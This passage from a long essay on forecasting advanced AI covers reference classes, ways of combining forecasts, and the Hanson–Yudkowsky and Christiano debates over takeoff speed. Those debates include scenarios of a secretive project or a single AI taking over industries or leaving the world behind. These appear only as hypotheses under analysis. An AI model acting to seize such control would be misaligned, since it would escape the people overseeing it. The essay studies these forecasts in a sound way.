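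The safety case did contain a flaw that the experts had missed. After the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Even if such collisions often destroyed planets, anyone able to ask the question would be living on a planet that had survived. This is a selection effect, a bias that arises because only certain outcomes leave anyone to observe them. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for it and arrived at an even lower risk, below one in a trillion per year, so the flaw turned out to be harmless.

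Independent arguments reduce the problem. The physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano gave three reasons not to fear that the Large Hadron Collider, near Geneva, would make a black hole that swallowed the Earth. Several theories imply that such a black hole would decay almost at once. If it didn't, it would be dangerous only if it could also quickly lose its electric charge, which seemed unlikely. And if black holes could both survive and lose their charge, those made by cosmic rays would have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. All three arguments would have to fail before there was much to fear. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano mentioned a probability below 10^-40 in a talk at Oxford, but no set of arguments could justify that figure.

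Ord and colleagues concede that the hardest number to estimate is the chance of the event if the argument is flawed. When a suitable reference class exists, its base rate is a natural choice. For example, a causal argument might have a 10% chance of being flawed, and the base rate might be 20%. If the argument implies a probability of 1%, the forecast is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.9%. If it implies 99%, the forecast is 91.1%. Anyone who puts a disputed event below 1%, as Hanson did for a sudden takeoff by a single hand-coded AI, must therefore be very confident in the argument or have good reason to expect a low probability even if it fails.

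This doesn't rule out tiny probabilities, since lottery organisers can calculate them reliably. *Probing the Improbable* acknowledges that the reasoning also applies to itself. It calculates that even someone who thought the paper's method 90% likely to be wrong should raise an estimate of one in a billion to about one in ten million.

### A worked forecast

The same arithmetic can combine a statistical model with a causal one. The numbers here are invented to show the method. Suppose that a model built from past cases gives a 5% chance that some event will happen within ten years, and a causal model gives 40%. A forecaster who trusts the statistical model more might weight them 0.7 and 0.3:

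0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 40% = 15.5%

The forecaster then observes something that is four times as likely under the causal model as under the other. Multiplying the causal model's weight by four gives 1.2, while the other weight stays at 0.7. Dividing both by their total of 1.9 gives new weights of about 0.63 and 0.37, and the forecast rises to about 27%. This assumes the observation changes only the weights, not the 5% and 40% estimates.

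| Starting weight on the causal model | Forecast before | Weight after the observation | Forecast after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8.5% | 0.31 | 15.8% |
| 0.3 | 15.5% | 0.63 | 27.1% |
| 0.5 | 22.5% | 0.80 | 33.0% |

Forecasters who start with different weights will gradually converge if they agree on how to read the evidence. After three independent observations of this strength, all three forecasts in the table would lie between 35% and 40%.

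Getting the factor of four is harder than it looks, because someone has to work out how probable the observation is under each model. A statistical model usually provides that probability, but Yudkowsky deliberately left such numbers out of his weak inside view. Years of steady, human-paced progress would count against his view, for example, but he gave no probability for such progress.

### Where the weights come from

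Economists can often use experience to decide how much weight to give each model. *Combining Models for Forecasting and Policy Analysis*, a post from the Federal Reserve, says that no model is right, but that comparing past predictions with outcomes shows which ones are worse. Forecasters of AGI have no such record. Sarma and colleagues note that there is no empirical basis for deciding how much weight to give AI researchers' knowledge of the subject relative to the forecasting ability of skilled general forecasters. In a tournament on existential risk that they cite, the two groups still disagreed substantially about AI after months of structured discussion.

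A reader of Muehlhauser's post suggested basing three quarters of an AI forecast on Hanson's growth modes and one quarter on current trends, but said they didn't know how to do this in practice. Another asked whether weighing many outside views was really just an inside view. Someone replied that it was, but so was picking one favourite reference class. Forecasters can at least fix their rules for choosing classes before they look at the question. This makes it harder to steer towards a preferred answer, although it doesn't make the rules correct.

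Forecasters must also choose a formula for combining the forecasts. Samotsvety, a small team of forecasters with strong records, drops its members' most extreme estimates and takes the geometric mean of the odds for the rest. In the worked example, with the same weights, a geometric mean of odds gives about 10% instead of 15.5%, because the higher estimate raises it less.

Combining also goes wrong when models share assumptions. If the forecaster in the example adds a second causal model that rests on the same premises and also gives 40%, the equally weighted average rises from 22.5% to about 28% without any new information. Sarma and colleagues are somewhat encouraged that surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates for AGI. But they warn that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, so their errors may be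 correlated. They value Davidson's framework mainly as a check on correlated errors, because it draws more broadly on the history of technology.

Averaging forecasts can also hide the most important disagreement between them. Sarma and colleagues describe one camp that expects existing methods to produce AGI by the early 2030s, given more computing power, and another that thinks AI needs a fundamentally new approach and expects AGI in the 2050s or later. The midpoint is around 2040, which neither camp expects. Sarma and colleagues therefore advise decision-makers to understand the models behind the forecasts instead of averaging them. Someone deciding what to research next should want to know which camp is right, which a combined date doesn't show.

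The usual reply to the problem of weights is that anyone who forecasts from a single model has also chosen weights, giving that model 1 and every other model 0, which is a much stronger judgement than 0.7 and 0.3. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, calls deciding from a single model "sequence thinking" and contrasts it with "cluster thinking", which draws on many perspectives and limits the influence of each. Karnofsky (2014), in *Worked example of the framework used in "Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty"*, combines three types of model for an imaginary decision, but cautions that real decisions usually involve more types, most of them hard to formalise.

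The reply works against a forecaster who offers one number from one model. It is weaker against someone who reports 5% and 40% separately and explains what each depends on. That person still needs a single probability to place a bet or buy insurance, but may not need one to decide what to investigate or which precautions make sense whichever estimate is right.

### How forecasters of AGI mix methods

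Much of the mixing that Sarma and colleagues describe happens within a single forecast. Models based on computing power extrapolate past trends in spending and hardware, then add a causal assumption about how much computation AGI will need. Some also include the effect of AI on AI research, which lets a forecaster quantify the feedback that Yudkowsky described. The trends usually rest on good data, but the causal assumptions are much less certain and can change the predicted date by decades.

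Sarma and colleagues expect forecasting to look more like quantitative finance if AGI is only a few years away. Forecasters would run a portfolio of statistical models on frequently updated data, such as computing budgets, test results and the share of code that AI writes inside companies, and human analysts would adjust the output for context. Forecasters would still start from a statistical estimate and adjust it, but the estimate would come from AI's own recent history. A forecaster who starts there has already judged that the last few years of AI are a better guide to the next few than farming, industry or evolution.

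## How to decide which past cases are similar

Every forecast so far has depended on someone's judgement that certain past cases resemble advanced AI. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing those cases the reference class problem.

### John Smith in Madeira

The Victorian logician John Venn pointed out that any person or event has an indefinite number of properties, and so belongs to an indefinite number of classes. His example in *The Logic of Chance* is John Smith, who is English and has tuberculosis. Suppose that living in Madeira harms nine out of ten English people but helps nine out of ten people with tuberculosis. Both statistics can be true, but they support opposite conclusions about whether Smith should go there.

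In the 1930s, the German philosopher of science Hans Reichenbach proposed using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. By that rule, Smith should find out how English people with tuberculosis have fared in Madeira. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Contrarianism and reference class forecasting* similarly advised intersecting the proposed classes to get a smaller, more relevant one. This works if the intersection has enough people in it. If only two such patients ever went to Madeira, Smith has to fall back on the wider classes, and neither is narrower because neither contains the other.

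The rule was even less help with AGI in 2008. The narrowest class that contained it was AGI itself, which had no past cases. To get any, a forecaster had to widen the class by ignoring some feature of AGI, such as its ability to do research or to copy itself. The dispute is largely about which features one can safely ignore.

*The reference class problem is your problem too* (Hájek 2007) argues that the problem affects every useful account of probability, including those that don't define it by frequencies. Suppose probabilities are degrees of belief. If a person may hold any beliefs that are consistent with one another, the account gives no guidance about what to believe. If the person should instead match beliefs to known frequencies, they still have to choose which frequencies to use. Hájek's own answer is to treat probabilities as conditional. Smith, for example, has one chance of improving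 given that he is English and another given that he has tuberculosis. These don't conflict, but he still has to decide which to act on.

*Resolving the reference class problem at scale* argues that statisticians can reduce the problem when they make a great many predictions at once, although their tools can't solve it for an individual case. An insurer whose estimates are too low for some group of drivers will find out and can correct them. Forecasters can't correct a forecast of AGI this way, because they don't have thousands of cases to check it against.

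### Four classes that contain advanced AI

People have put advanced AI in at least four classes, with very different results.

| Class | Past members | What a forecaster would expect of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Prophecies of a new world | Predictions of an imminent new age, mostly religious | The great change won't come |
| Economic transitions | The rise of humans, farming, industry | Much faster growth, shared among many owners |
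| General-purpose technologies | Electricity, the internet | Large effects spread over decades |
| New kinds of optimisation process | Natural selection, human thought | A change far larger than any earlier trend suggests |

In *Reference class of the unclassreferenceable*, the LessWrong writer taw chose prophecies as the reference class for a technological singularity. Taw gave them a success rate of 0% and concluded that a singularity deserves a very low probability. Taw also invited readers to find a convincing class in which superhuman AI is likely, but doubted that anyone would. Yudkowsky had taw in mind when he complained of "reference class tennis".

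Nobody can check the 0%, because taw didn't list the prophecies. Even if every one of them had failed, that wouldn't justify a probability of zero. By Laplace's rule, after 200 failures and no successes, the next prophecy would have a 1 in 202 chance of coming true, or about 0.5%.

A commenter on the same post preferred the class of enormous changes in society, and pointed out that better ways of processing information had been crucial to many of them. On that view AI looks like a strong candidate for the next one. But unlike taw's class, this one contains only changes that happened, and leaves out every invention that people expected to transform the world but that didn't. The classes of economic transitions, general-purpose technologies and optimisation processes have the same flaw. We can use all these classes to get some idea of how large or fast a change would be if AI caused one, but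 not how likely AI is to cause it.

Another commenter, Roko, argued that reference classes work because things with the same visible features usually share hidden features too, and the hidden features determine what happens to them. A class is therefore useful only if the visible feature that defines it correlates with those hidden features.

Readers tried this out on cryonics, the practice of freezing people who have died in the hope that later medicine can revive them. taw had grouped it with all the other promises of eternal life, which have failed. Another reader grouped it with heart transplants and resuscitation, which reversed what doctors had once considered irreversible death, but then objected that the heart is basically a pump, whereas cryonics has to preserve a brain. To choose between the two classes, this reader had to ask how each treatment works.

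### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, compare AI with electricity and the internet. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they predict that AI will transform economies and societies, but over decades. They distinguish between inventing new methods, developing useful products and adopting those products, and expect each to move at its own pace.

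In slides also called *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan uses the electrification of factories as an analogy. Many early adopters replaced a central steam engine with a large electric motor and gained little. The big gains came decades later, after owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory floor to suit the flow of work. Better motors alone would not have brought those gains much sooner.

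*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) says the core of Narayanan and Kapoor's thesis is a causal account of how technology affects society, not a sorting of technologies into normal and abnormal ones. On this account, AI has its effects when people deploy it, and many of the limits on its power lie outside the AI system, so an AI could not remove them by improving its own design. Air traffic control, for example, still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology, despite the enormous cost of not modernising it.

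In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI's effects to be slow even if its abilities keep advancing rapidly. They therefore told readers who had been disappointed by OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025 not to count the disappointment in favour of their view. A breakthrough the next day should not have counted against it either. This makes their forecast hard to test with news about new models. Evidence about how quickly organisations change would be a fairer test.

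*AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that gradual effects don't show that a technology is continuous with past ones, because a change can begin gradually and still turn out unlike anything before it. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a report on what might follow human-level AI, allows that AGI may change society no more than the internet or smartphones did, or may lead to systems that outperform whole groups of people at nearly everything.

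Narayanan and Kapoor are much stricter about forecasts of extinction. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they write that extinction caused by AI has no reference class, although this is a matter of degree. The accuracy of a forecast depends on how closely the process behind the new event resembles the one behind past events. Past tosses of a coin are an excellent guide to future ones. Estimates of car accidents might vary by 20% depending on the data used, which is good enough for an insurer. Political crises are harder to forecast, and Narayanan and Kapoor consider extinction from AI far harder still.

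They allow that past technologies offer qualitative lessons about AI, but not probabilities that a government should act on. Their own forecast of decades rests on similar comparisons. It is easier to defend because it concerns how fast people adopt new technology, for which there is plenty of historical evidence, and because "decades" is imprecise.

The choice of reference class matters more for some questions than for others. In *AI Reference Classes*, Freitas Groff (2023) tried different ways of choosing and combining classes. The resulting starting probabilities for human extinction caused by AGI by 2070 ran from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, a more than 1,600-fold difference. Estimates of the share of current human resources that AGI would come to control ran from 5% to 60%, which still leaves a lot of doubt but is only a 12-fold difference.

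### Reference class tennis

Yudkowsky treated the argument as a game, writing "PONG" in his reply to taw. He put taw's scepticism in the class of "beliefs the future will be just like the past", which he also gave a success rate of zero. He summarised taw's position as "on average, nothing ever happens for the first time", a rule that would have ruled out the Wright brothers' aeroplane. taw replied that highly unusual things do happen, but that people can rarely predict them reliably, however obvious they seem afterwards.

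Yudkowsky doubted that people often succeed in forecasting 20 years ahead by picking a convenient reference class and ignoring the details. A reader replied that people have repeatedly feared that coal, food or oil was about to run out, and that the economy kept growing at 2 to 3% a year even though the details supported those fears. Yudkowsky thought the reader might have chosen these cases because they fit, and listed nuclear weapons, the moon landing and the internet, which no one would have forecast from earlier decades alone. The reader answered that none of those had changed the long-run rate of growth. Yudkowsky and the reader were forecasting different things, and the history of growth was a good guide to later growth but a poor guide to which inventions would appear.

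In *Outside View as Conversation-Halter*, Yudkowsky wrote that if he had to choose a reference class, he would choose great changes in the nature of optimisation. But he preferred not to choose one, because it becomes clear only afterwards which class fits. If one AI suddenly gets far ahead of everyone else, people will say that it resembled the origin of life. If the whole economy speeds up, they will say that it resembled the start of farming, and if nothing happens, they will compare the forecasters to failed prophets.

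Yudkowsky then examined why the outside view works for predicting when students will finish their homework. In his made-up record, which has more than 150 similar cases besides the ones he lists, students expect to finish 8 to 10 days before the deadline and actually finish 1 or 2 days before it. A new student finished the last three assignments 1, 1 and 2 days early, and plans to finish the next one 8 days early. A forecaster can say "probably 1 day" and refuse to listen to reasons why this time will be different, because the record covers both how the student works and how unreliable the student's plans are. Yudkowsky compared this to drawing another ball from a barrel after many similar draws.

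For AI, he took Hanson's four doubling times as the equivalent record. He found the extrapolation interesting but didn't accept it. He objected mainly to a warning Hanson had added in June 2008, to expect excuses for treating the next transition as an exception. The reason for distrusting such excuses comes from experiments on homework and shopping, which don't show that four growth rates contain all the relevant evidence about self-improving AI, or that thinking about how such AI would work makes a forecast worse.

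Hanson replied in the comments that this was unfair. He said he had spent more time than most people on Yudkowsky's arguments, had written much more than one projection, and had continued long after the June post. His criticism had been that Yudkowsky's concepts were a poor fit for the subject, which is a reason to keep talking. Yudkowsky accepted that Hanson didn't usually try to end arguments, but still thought the June post had done so by making anyone who disagreed seem eager to show off. Another reader thought Hanson had only been predicting which kinds of evidence would fail to persuade him.

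In the same thread, the dispute over which class to use soon started again. Hanson wrote that the obvious outside view of a future meeting with aliens was the record of earlier contacts between peoples. Yudkowsky asked why one shouldn't instead extrapolate from the trend of contacts becoming more peaceful as technology advanced, and expect extremely peaceful aliens. He suspected, much as he had in 2005, that people pick a class to support what they already believe.

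Yudkowsky wanted to list the underlying events without labels such as "singularity" and ask how much evidence each one provides about AI. He expected farming to look like weak evidence without the label. Hanson wanted to compare concepts openly, including how ambiguous they are and how useful they have been to the people who used them before. Both proposals would help, because a shared label can hide differences between events, and describing each event afresh can miss what they have in common.

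### What a hammer is similar to

Hanson had defended his choice of concepts more fully in "Abstraction, Not Analogy", a November 2008 post in Hanson and Yudkowsky's collection. He rejected the idea that he was relying on surface resemblance while Yudkowsky looked at deep causes. An abstraction ignores some details of a thing to emphasise others, and which details matter depends on the question.

His example was a hammer. To work out how hard it hits, you need to know its length, the mass of its head and how much energy it loses in the recoil. To judge whether to hold it up in a thunderstorm, you need to know that it is long and conducts electricity. If you want to hang it on a wall as decoration, its texture and colour matter. A mask with the same colours would be a sensible comparison for someone decorating a room, but not for someone packing a toolbox. So whether a feature is deep or superficial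 depends on the purpose of the comparison.

Hanson argued that economists who study innovation and growth already had suitable concepts for analysing AI. He understood Yudkowsky's scenario to involve a largely self-contained system whose ability depends mainly on what it knows, and which suddenly grows faster because its growth feeds back on itself more strongly. He wrote that thousands of researchers had spent decades testing concepts for such systems. He used those concepts to argue that humans, farming and industry were relevantly similar to AI.

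Yudkowsky replied to Hanson the next day in "Whence Your Abstractions?". He wrote that using one word, "singularity", for human brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI was "very nearly to finish your thesis right there". He thought Hanson had skipped over how to decide where to draw the boundary of a class.

Hanson had said that how hard a hammer is to carry in a toolkit depends on its volume and mass. Yudkowsky pointed out that a thin pin ten feet long has little of either but would be very awkward to carry. Anyone who imagines fitting it in the box will see that shape matters too, and add it to the list. He thought people choose the right features by imagining the causes at work, so even a forecaster who ends with an outside view has to start with some inside view. He also observed that none of Hanson's examples involved predicting something about the hammer by comparing it with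 other objects. The growth forecast does use such comparisons to make predictions about AI.

Hanson replied that everything is new at some point, and that people can only make sense of new things with concepts they formed from old ones. Yudkowsky, too, arrived at his concept of an "optimisation process" by thinking about older cases, namely evolution and human designers, and he needed causal reasoning to decide that AI belonged with them.

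The long testing that Hanson cites is a good reason to trust the economics of innovation in general, but it gives less support to his series, which groups farming and industry with the rise of humans. Economists have tested growth theory mainly on industrial countries with decent statistics. The grouping is much more Hanson's own idea, and it depends on the ancient data that Garfinkel questioned. Yudkowsky showed that choosing a class takes causal reasoning, but that doesn't show that his own causal reasoning was right.

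### Engelbart's tools

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued in detail over one modern case. Hanson introduced it with an imaginary company, UberTool, which plans to improve a set of tools, use the improved tools to improve them again, and keep everything secret until it can take over most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of working.

The nearest real example he knew was Douglas Engelbart, an American computer pioneer. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help people build better tools. Engelbart saw early how closely such tools could reinforce one another, and led a skilled team that worked on the idea for years. In 1968 the team demonstrated the mouse, video conferencing, email and hypertext (the system of links that web pages now use) to a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco. By the early 1970s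 Engelbart had lost most of his funding, and the team dispersed.

Hanson thought Engelbart's case should worry anyone who expected a small AI project to take over. Engelbart had understood the most powerful invention of his century well before most people, and had tried to exploit the same kind of feedback that Yudkowsky described. Yet his tools didn't make even his own team radically productive. Hanson doubted that Engelbart would have done much better if he had visited the future and seen modern software, because useful tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. Hanson asked why a small group of AI minds should do better.

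Yudkowsky found the comparison between a computer mouse and a self-improving AI flabbergasting. He agreed that Engelbart could not have taken over the world, but thought this was because the team controlled so little of the process. It bought its chips and electricity from other companies and could not improve either. He thought that even making them itself would not have been enough, because computers didn't yet speed up computer design enough for the gains to multiply. He also said that Engelbart doesn't seem to have tried to become Bill Gates, and that in one sense "computer mice did take over the world", although through ordinary economic growth.

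The most useful part of this exchange was Hanson's list of what determines how far the winner of a technological race gets ahead. It included how easily information leaks, how much competitors depend on one another's products, and whether quality depends on a few large choices or many small ones. Yudkowsky agreed with every item and added "recursivity", meaning how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. He thought this and the advantage that early wins give in later rounds explained why human brains had taken over and Engelbart hadn't. Hanson wasn't sure he understood recursivity, and saw no reason to think that AIs would build on early wins more than human tool-makers do.

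With such a list, two people can compare AI with Engelbart's team item by item instead of arguing about overall similarity. An AI company that buys chips from a supplier resembles Engelbart's team in that respect, but it differs if its product can do the work of its own researchers, which a mouse could not. Hanson's example is weaker for being the only one, and one failed attempt can't settle how much each item matters. But in responding to it, Yudkowsky had to name the conditions under which feedback stays local, and later observers can check whether an AI project meets them.

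### Whether to drop the words

Kokotajlo, who had recommended the outside view in his 2019 review of forecasting research, came to think that the term did more harm than good. In *Taboo “Outside View”* (2021), he listed things he had heard people call the outside view, including counting similar cases, extending a trend, averaging several methods, deferring to experts, correcting for a suspected bias, and dismissing an idea because it sounds like science fiction. Ajeya Cotra's well-known AI forecast appeared on both his list of outside views and his list of inside views.

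Kokotajlo guessed that only about 20% of uses of the term "outside view" involved a reference class. This matters because the evidence from planning and forecasting supports reference classes specifically. Someone who feels that a community is too excited about AI, and adds ten years to a forecast to compensate, is relying on intuition to judge the size of the bias and to assume there are no others. Calling that an outside view wrongly implies that it has the same support. Kokotajlo didn't object to any of the methods, even the distrust of weird ideas, but he asked people to name the one they were using instead.

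A critical reviewer thought Kokotajlo's taboo went too far, noting that people also misuse "truth" and "entropy" but nobody proposes giving up those words. The reviewer had found the distinction between inside and outside views very useful in practice, and recalled that conversations tended to get worse when someone invoked the taboo. The reviewer thought it would be enough to ask people what they meant. Kokotajlo called this milder advice very sensible but stood by his own version. Another reader argued that the methods within each list do have something in common, since those on one list look for patterns and those on the other look at mechanisms.

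That is a fair defence of the distinction, but it doesn't answer Kokotajlo's point about borrowed credibility. Prompted by Yudkowsky, Kokotajlo added a note that a reference class needs a larger sample and closer similarity than an analogy does. By that standard, the 172 roads are a reference class, while Hanson's three growth transitions and Yudkowsky's two new kinds of optimisation are analogies, and each of them needs to show that his analogy is a good one.

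### Tests for an analogy

In *Models and Analogies in Science* (1963), the British philosopher of science Mary Hesse proposed tests for arguments from analogy. The two cases must have observable similarities, and in the known case those similarities must be causally linked to the outcome. The analogy fails if the new case is known to differ in something essential to that link. For example, someone might argue that the Moon has life because Earth does, and both are rocky globes lit by the Sun. This analogy fails because life on Earth depends on liquid water and air, which the Moon's surface lacks.

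Paul Bartha developed this approach in *By Parallel Reasoning* (2010). He argues that people who reason by analogy must say exactly how the shared features and the outcome are connected in the known case, and must have some reason to think the same connection could hold in the new one. An argument that meets both requirements is plausible enough to take seriously, but meeting them doesn't give it a probability.

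Small asteroid strikes are a good guide to large ones because the same physics governs both. Nobody has directly observed an impact big enough to cause a global catastrophe, but scientists have observed thousands of small ones. Narayanan and Kapoor explain that scientists can use these to model how the frequency of impacts changes with their energy. Scientists can then extend that relationship to sizes nobody has seen.

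taw's comparison does poorly. Prophecies of divine intervention failed because nobody was carrying out the intervention, while engineers build AI systems that other people can test. What may carry over is the psychology, since people who long for a new world tend to believe too readily that it is near. That is a reason to discount enthusiastic forecasters. It has no bearing on what a machine can do.

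Narayanan and Kapoor have a clear reason for comparing AI with earlier technologies. New technologies take decades to deliver their benefits because people have to reorganise their work around them. The analogy holds only if people still do the reorganising. An electric motor couldn't redesign a factory, but if AI systems can plan the changes, write the software and train the staff, one important cause of delay becomes weaker. Laws, contracts and institutions could still slow everything down.

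Hanson has a plausible reason to expect faster growth from AI, since it could relieve a shortage of labour. He explains much less about why the earlier speed-ups were of similar size. Yudkowsky asked him in 2008 why they had resembled one another and whether the same causes still applied. Without an answer, the part of the forecast that supplies its numbers lacks the connection Bartha asks for. Hanson could provide it by identifying something that limited each earlier speed-up and would also limit the next.

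Yudkowsky's comparison has the clearest mechanism, because natural selection and human thought both found designs that earlier processes could not. If AI is much better than people at searching for designs, a very large change is plausible. But he relied on self-redesign to predict a sudden takeoff, and he also held that neither natural selection nor human thought had done much to redesign itself. Natural selection took billions of years to produce people, and people took many thousands of years to produce computers. Neither precedent supports expecting an AI to leave the rest of the world behind within days, so that expectation has to rest on the argument about feedback.

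## What the rise of humans shows about sudden jumps in ability

Natural selection shaped animal brains for hundreds of millions of years before one species learned to farm, write and fly to the Moon. People who expect a fast takeoff often cite this history, because it is the only known case of an optimisation process producing general intelligence. Critics mostly accept the history but doubt that a single case is much evidence about AI, which people build by different methods and for different purposes.

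### Chimpanzees and people

The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated about seven million years ago. Human brains are now about four times as large as chimpanzee brains, but the difference in what the two species can do is far larger. Scott Alexander, in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, points out that the number of neurons also roughly quadrupled between rhesus monkeys and chimpanzees, with little effect. He compares these increases with the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3, a language model with about 100 times as many parameters (adjustable numbers). As Alexander explains Yudkowsky's view, most such increases might bring modest gains until one transforms the world.

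The change was also quick by evolutionary standards. If brains began 500 million years ago, the last seven million years are 1.4% of their history. AI research is about 70 years old, so at the same relative pace, AI would go from chimpanzee level to human level in about a year. Alexander calls the comparison forced, and it depends heavily on the starting point. Counting from the first life, about four billion years ago, reduces the estimate to six weeks.

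Yudkowsky wrote in his 2013 report that the fourfold difference in brain size "tells us very little", because the two species probably differ mostly in how their brains work. An organ's size can change quickly under strong selection, so if an early ancestor's brain had only needed enlarging, humans would probably have appeared much sooner.

Yudkowsky learned more from brains growing while their design was improving. The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation let it do the same work with 19%. If extra thinking had brought little advantage, later generations would have kept using less energy and ended up with smaller brains. Brains grew instead, so he inferred that better designs had made extra brain tissue more valuable. Similarly, when lighting becomes cheaper to run, people may use so much more of it that their bills go up.

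He also thought it significant that no other species had come close to human intelligence. If each gain in intelligence had been much harder than the last, the leader would have slowed down and others would have caught up. Millions of species are poisonous, for instance, and none is far more poisonous than all the others.

This last argument is weaker than it looks. Civilisation is only about 10,000 years old, so a species a million years behind humans would be close by evolutionary standards and still have no cities. Humans may also have displaced their nearest competitors, such as the Neanderthals, who are now extinct and whose brains may have been larger than ours. The growth of the brain is better evidence, and it suggests that greater intelligence remained an advantage throughout the evolution from apes to humans. However, it doesn't show how much smarter each enlargement made our ancestors.

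### Christiano's reply

By 2021 Paul Christiano had taken over from Hanson as the main defender of gradual change. In his 2018 essay "Takeoff Speeds", he predicted that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. That would be much faster than any growth on record, and he put the chance of something even faster at about one in three.

Christiano responds to the chimpanzee argument by saying that natural selection was hardly selecting for the abilities that later made humans powerful (quoted in Richard Ngo's *Continuing the takeoffs debate*). A chimpanzee has more offspring if it finds food, avoids injury and gets on with its group. It gains little from designing tools or teaching the next generation. Simple changes that would have made chimpanzees far better at these things could therefore have gone unused for millions of years. Once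 circumstances made these abilities useful for survival, selection could improve them quickly, because the easy improvements were still available.

AI developers, by contrast, want useful systems from the start. If an easy change would make a product ten times better, they will make it as soon as they find it, so they are likely to build and sell weak versions of an ability before strong ones. Alexander compares evolution to a company that makes excellent products for years without a sales department. When the chief executive creates one, sales leap from almost nothing to millions, but only because the company had neglected an obvious step.

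Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, gave another example in the comments on *Continuing the takeoffs debate*. A student who has spent years on physics takes up abstract algebra because relativity requires it, and learns it much faster than a beginner would. A graph of the student's ability in algebra seems to show a sudden jump, while a graph of their ability in physics rises smoothly. In this comparison, physics stands for reproductive success and algebra stands for technology.

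In the 2021 exchange, Yudkowsky accepted that people who aim for general ability might get a different curve from evolution's. But he thought Christiano had missed evidence from human evolution about what kinds of minds are possible. Selection had favoured brains that were good at chipping hand axes and outwitting other people, and those same brains could design a nuclear power station, which none of their ancestors had needed to do. A fairly small addition to an ape's brain had opened up an enormous range of new tasks. If such an addition exists, its existence doesn't depend on what selection happened to favour, and AI developers may come across something similar.

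He also doubted that weaker versions of a technology usually have proportionally weaker effects. Nobody launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin that contained 95% of its ideas and handled 10% of its transactions. Alexander illustrates the point with an imaginary AI whose IQ triples every year. The rise from 5 to 15 leads only to a minor paper, but the rise from 66 to 200 changes everything, even though the rate of progress is the same.

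Evolution took one path to general intelligence, and ability rose sharply near the end. Christiano thinks developers can find a more gradual path because they are looking for one, whereas Yudkowsky thinks the sharp rise is inherent to the problem. Both accounts fit the history, and a single case can't show which is right. Alexander came away persuaded that people shouldn't put much weight on the chimpanzee comparison. He added that Yudkowsky had recommended looking past analogies in 2013 but kept returning to this one.

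### Whether developers could miss something too

Christiano's reply depends on developers not overlooking simple, powerful improvements for long. Ngo doubted this and gave only a 30% chance that they would continually pursue all such improvements. Most AI researchers dismissed neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a critical book about them in 1969. Ngo also suspected that no one would have predicted, before seeing an example, that learning from one another would be so valuable to apes.

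Developers may also be unable to train for exactly what they want. They trained GPT-3 to predict the next piece of text and hoped that it would gain other skills as a result, as humans gained the ability to do algebra through selection for life on the savannah. An ability that nobody trained for directly could then appear suddenly. Shah replied that developers still judge the finished systems by their usefulness and use those judgements to decide what to build next. Natural selection never selected for technology in this way.

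In a footnote, Ngo made a counterpoint that favours Christiano's gradual path. An animal dies if it isn't competent at everything its life demands, but an AI system can be valuable while it is bad at half of a job, because people do the other half. Partial abilities are therefore worth more to AI developers than they were to evolving apes.

In the comments, Ngo proposed a thought experiment that isolates the disagreement. Suppose people bred monkeys for many generations, always choosing those that seemed to be making the most progress towards a technological civilisation. Ngo asked whether the monkeys' rise would be much smoother than ours was. Shah thought it would, at least if the breeders could reward early signs of intelligence and culture. Ngo leaned slightly the other way. Nobody can run the experiment, and readers of the post disagreed about which answers to Ngo's questions would support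 a fast takeoff. Ngo shifted only a little towards expecting a fast takeoff, partly because the discussion had by then narrowed to a small part of what matters.

### The part that culture played

Much of the gap between humans and chimpanzees may have little to do with individual brains. People with essentially modern anatomy lived for more than 100,000 years before anyone farmed, and nearly everything that makes humans powerful came after farming began. People developed these abilities by passing on what they had learned, and a person without that inherited knowledge would still be clever but would not know how to smelt iron.

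Yudkowsky wrote in 2013 that the more of the gap one attributes to writing or larger populations, the less one can attribute to better brains. But he thought the causes depended on each other, since chimpanzees that could transfer skills directly from one brain to another would probably still not understand linear algebra in a million years. The two causes are hard to separate because general reasoning and rich culture seem to have appeared at about the same time.

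Ngo cites research suggesting why culture might take off abruptly. If each learner copies a skill correctly 90% of the time, the first mistake comes on the tenth attempt on average. At 95% it comes on the twentieth, and at 99% on the hundredth. A modest improvement in memory or attention can therefore make a large difference to how much a group retains. One reader objected that some skills are much easier to copy than others, so a species would begin to retain fishing long before it could retain house-building, making the change gradual. Ngo thought this a good point, but answered that accuracy matters more when one skill builds on another.

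If culture explains the jump, AI may not be able to repeat it, because the shift from accumulating almost no knowledge to accumulating some can happen only once. Yudkowsky replied that people may be barely past that threshold. They pass on skills slowly and badly, he argued, whereas AI systems could copy them exactly, and a thousand copies of one brilliant mind could share everything they learned. He also questioned whether the main gain came from crossing the threshold, since the printing press seemed to bring larger returns than speech or writing had.

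Language models have already crossed part of this threshold, because developers train them on a large share of what people have written. The models did not have to discover arithmetic or metallurgy for themselves, so the rise of humans is a poor guide to their early progress. It may be a better guide to what happens if they start adding to human knowledge faster than people can.

### How often technology jumps

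Christiano could also appeal to the history of inventions, which contains many more cases. The group AI Impacts spent several years looking for abrupt progress in technology and reported the results in its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantively updated in 2020).

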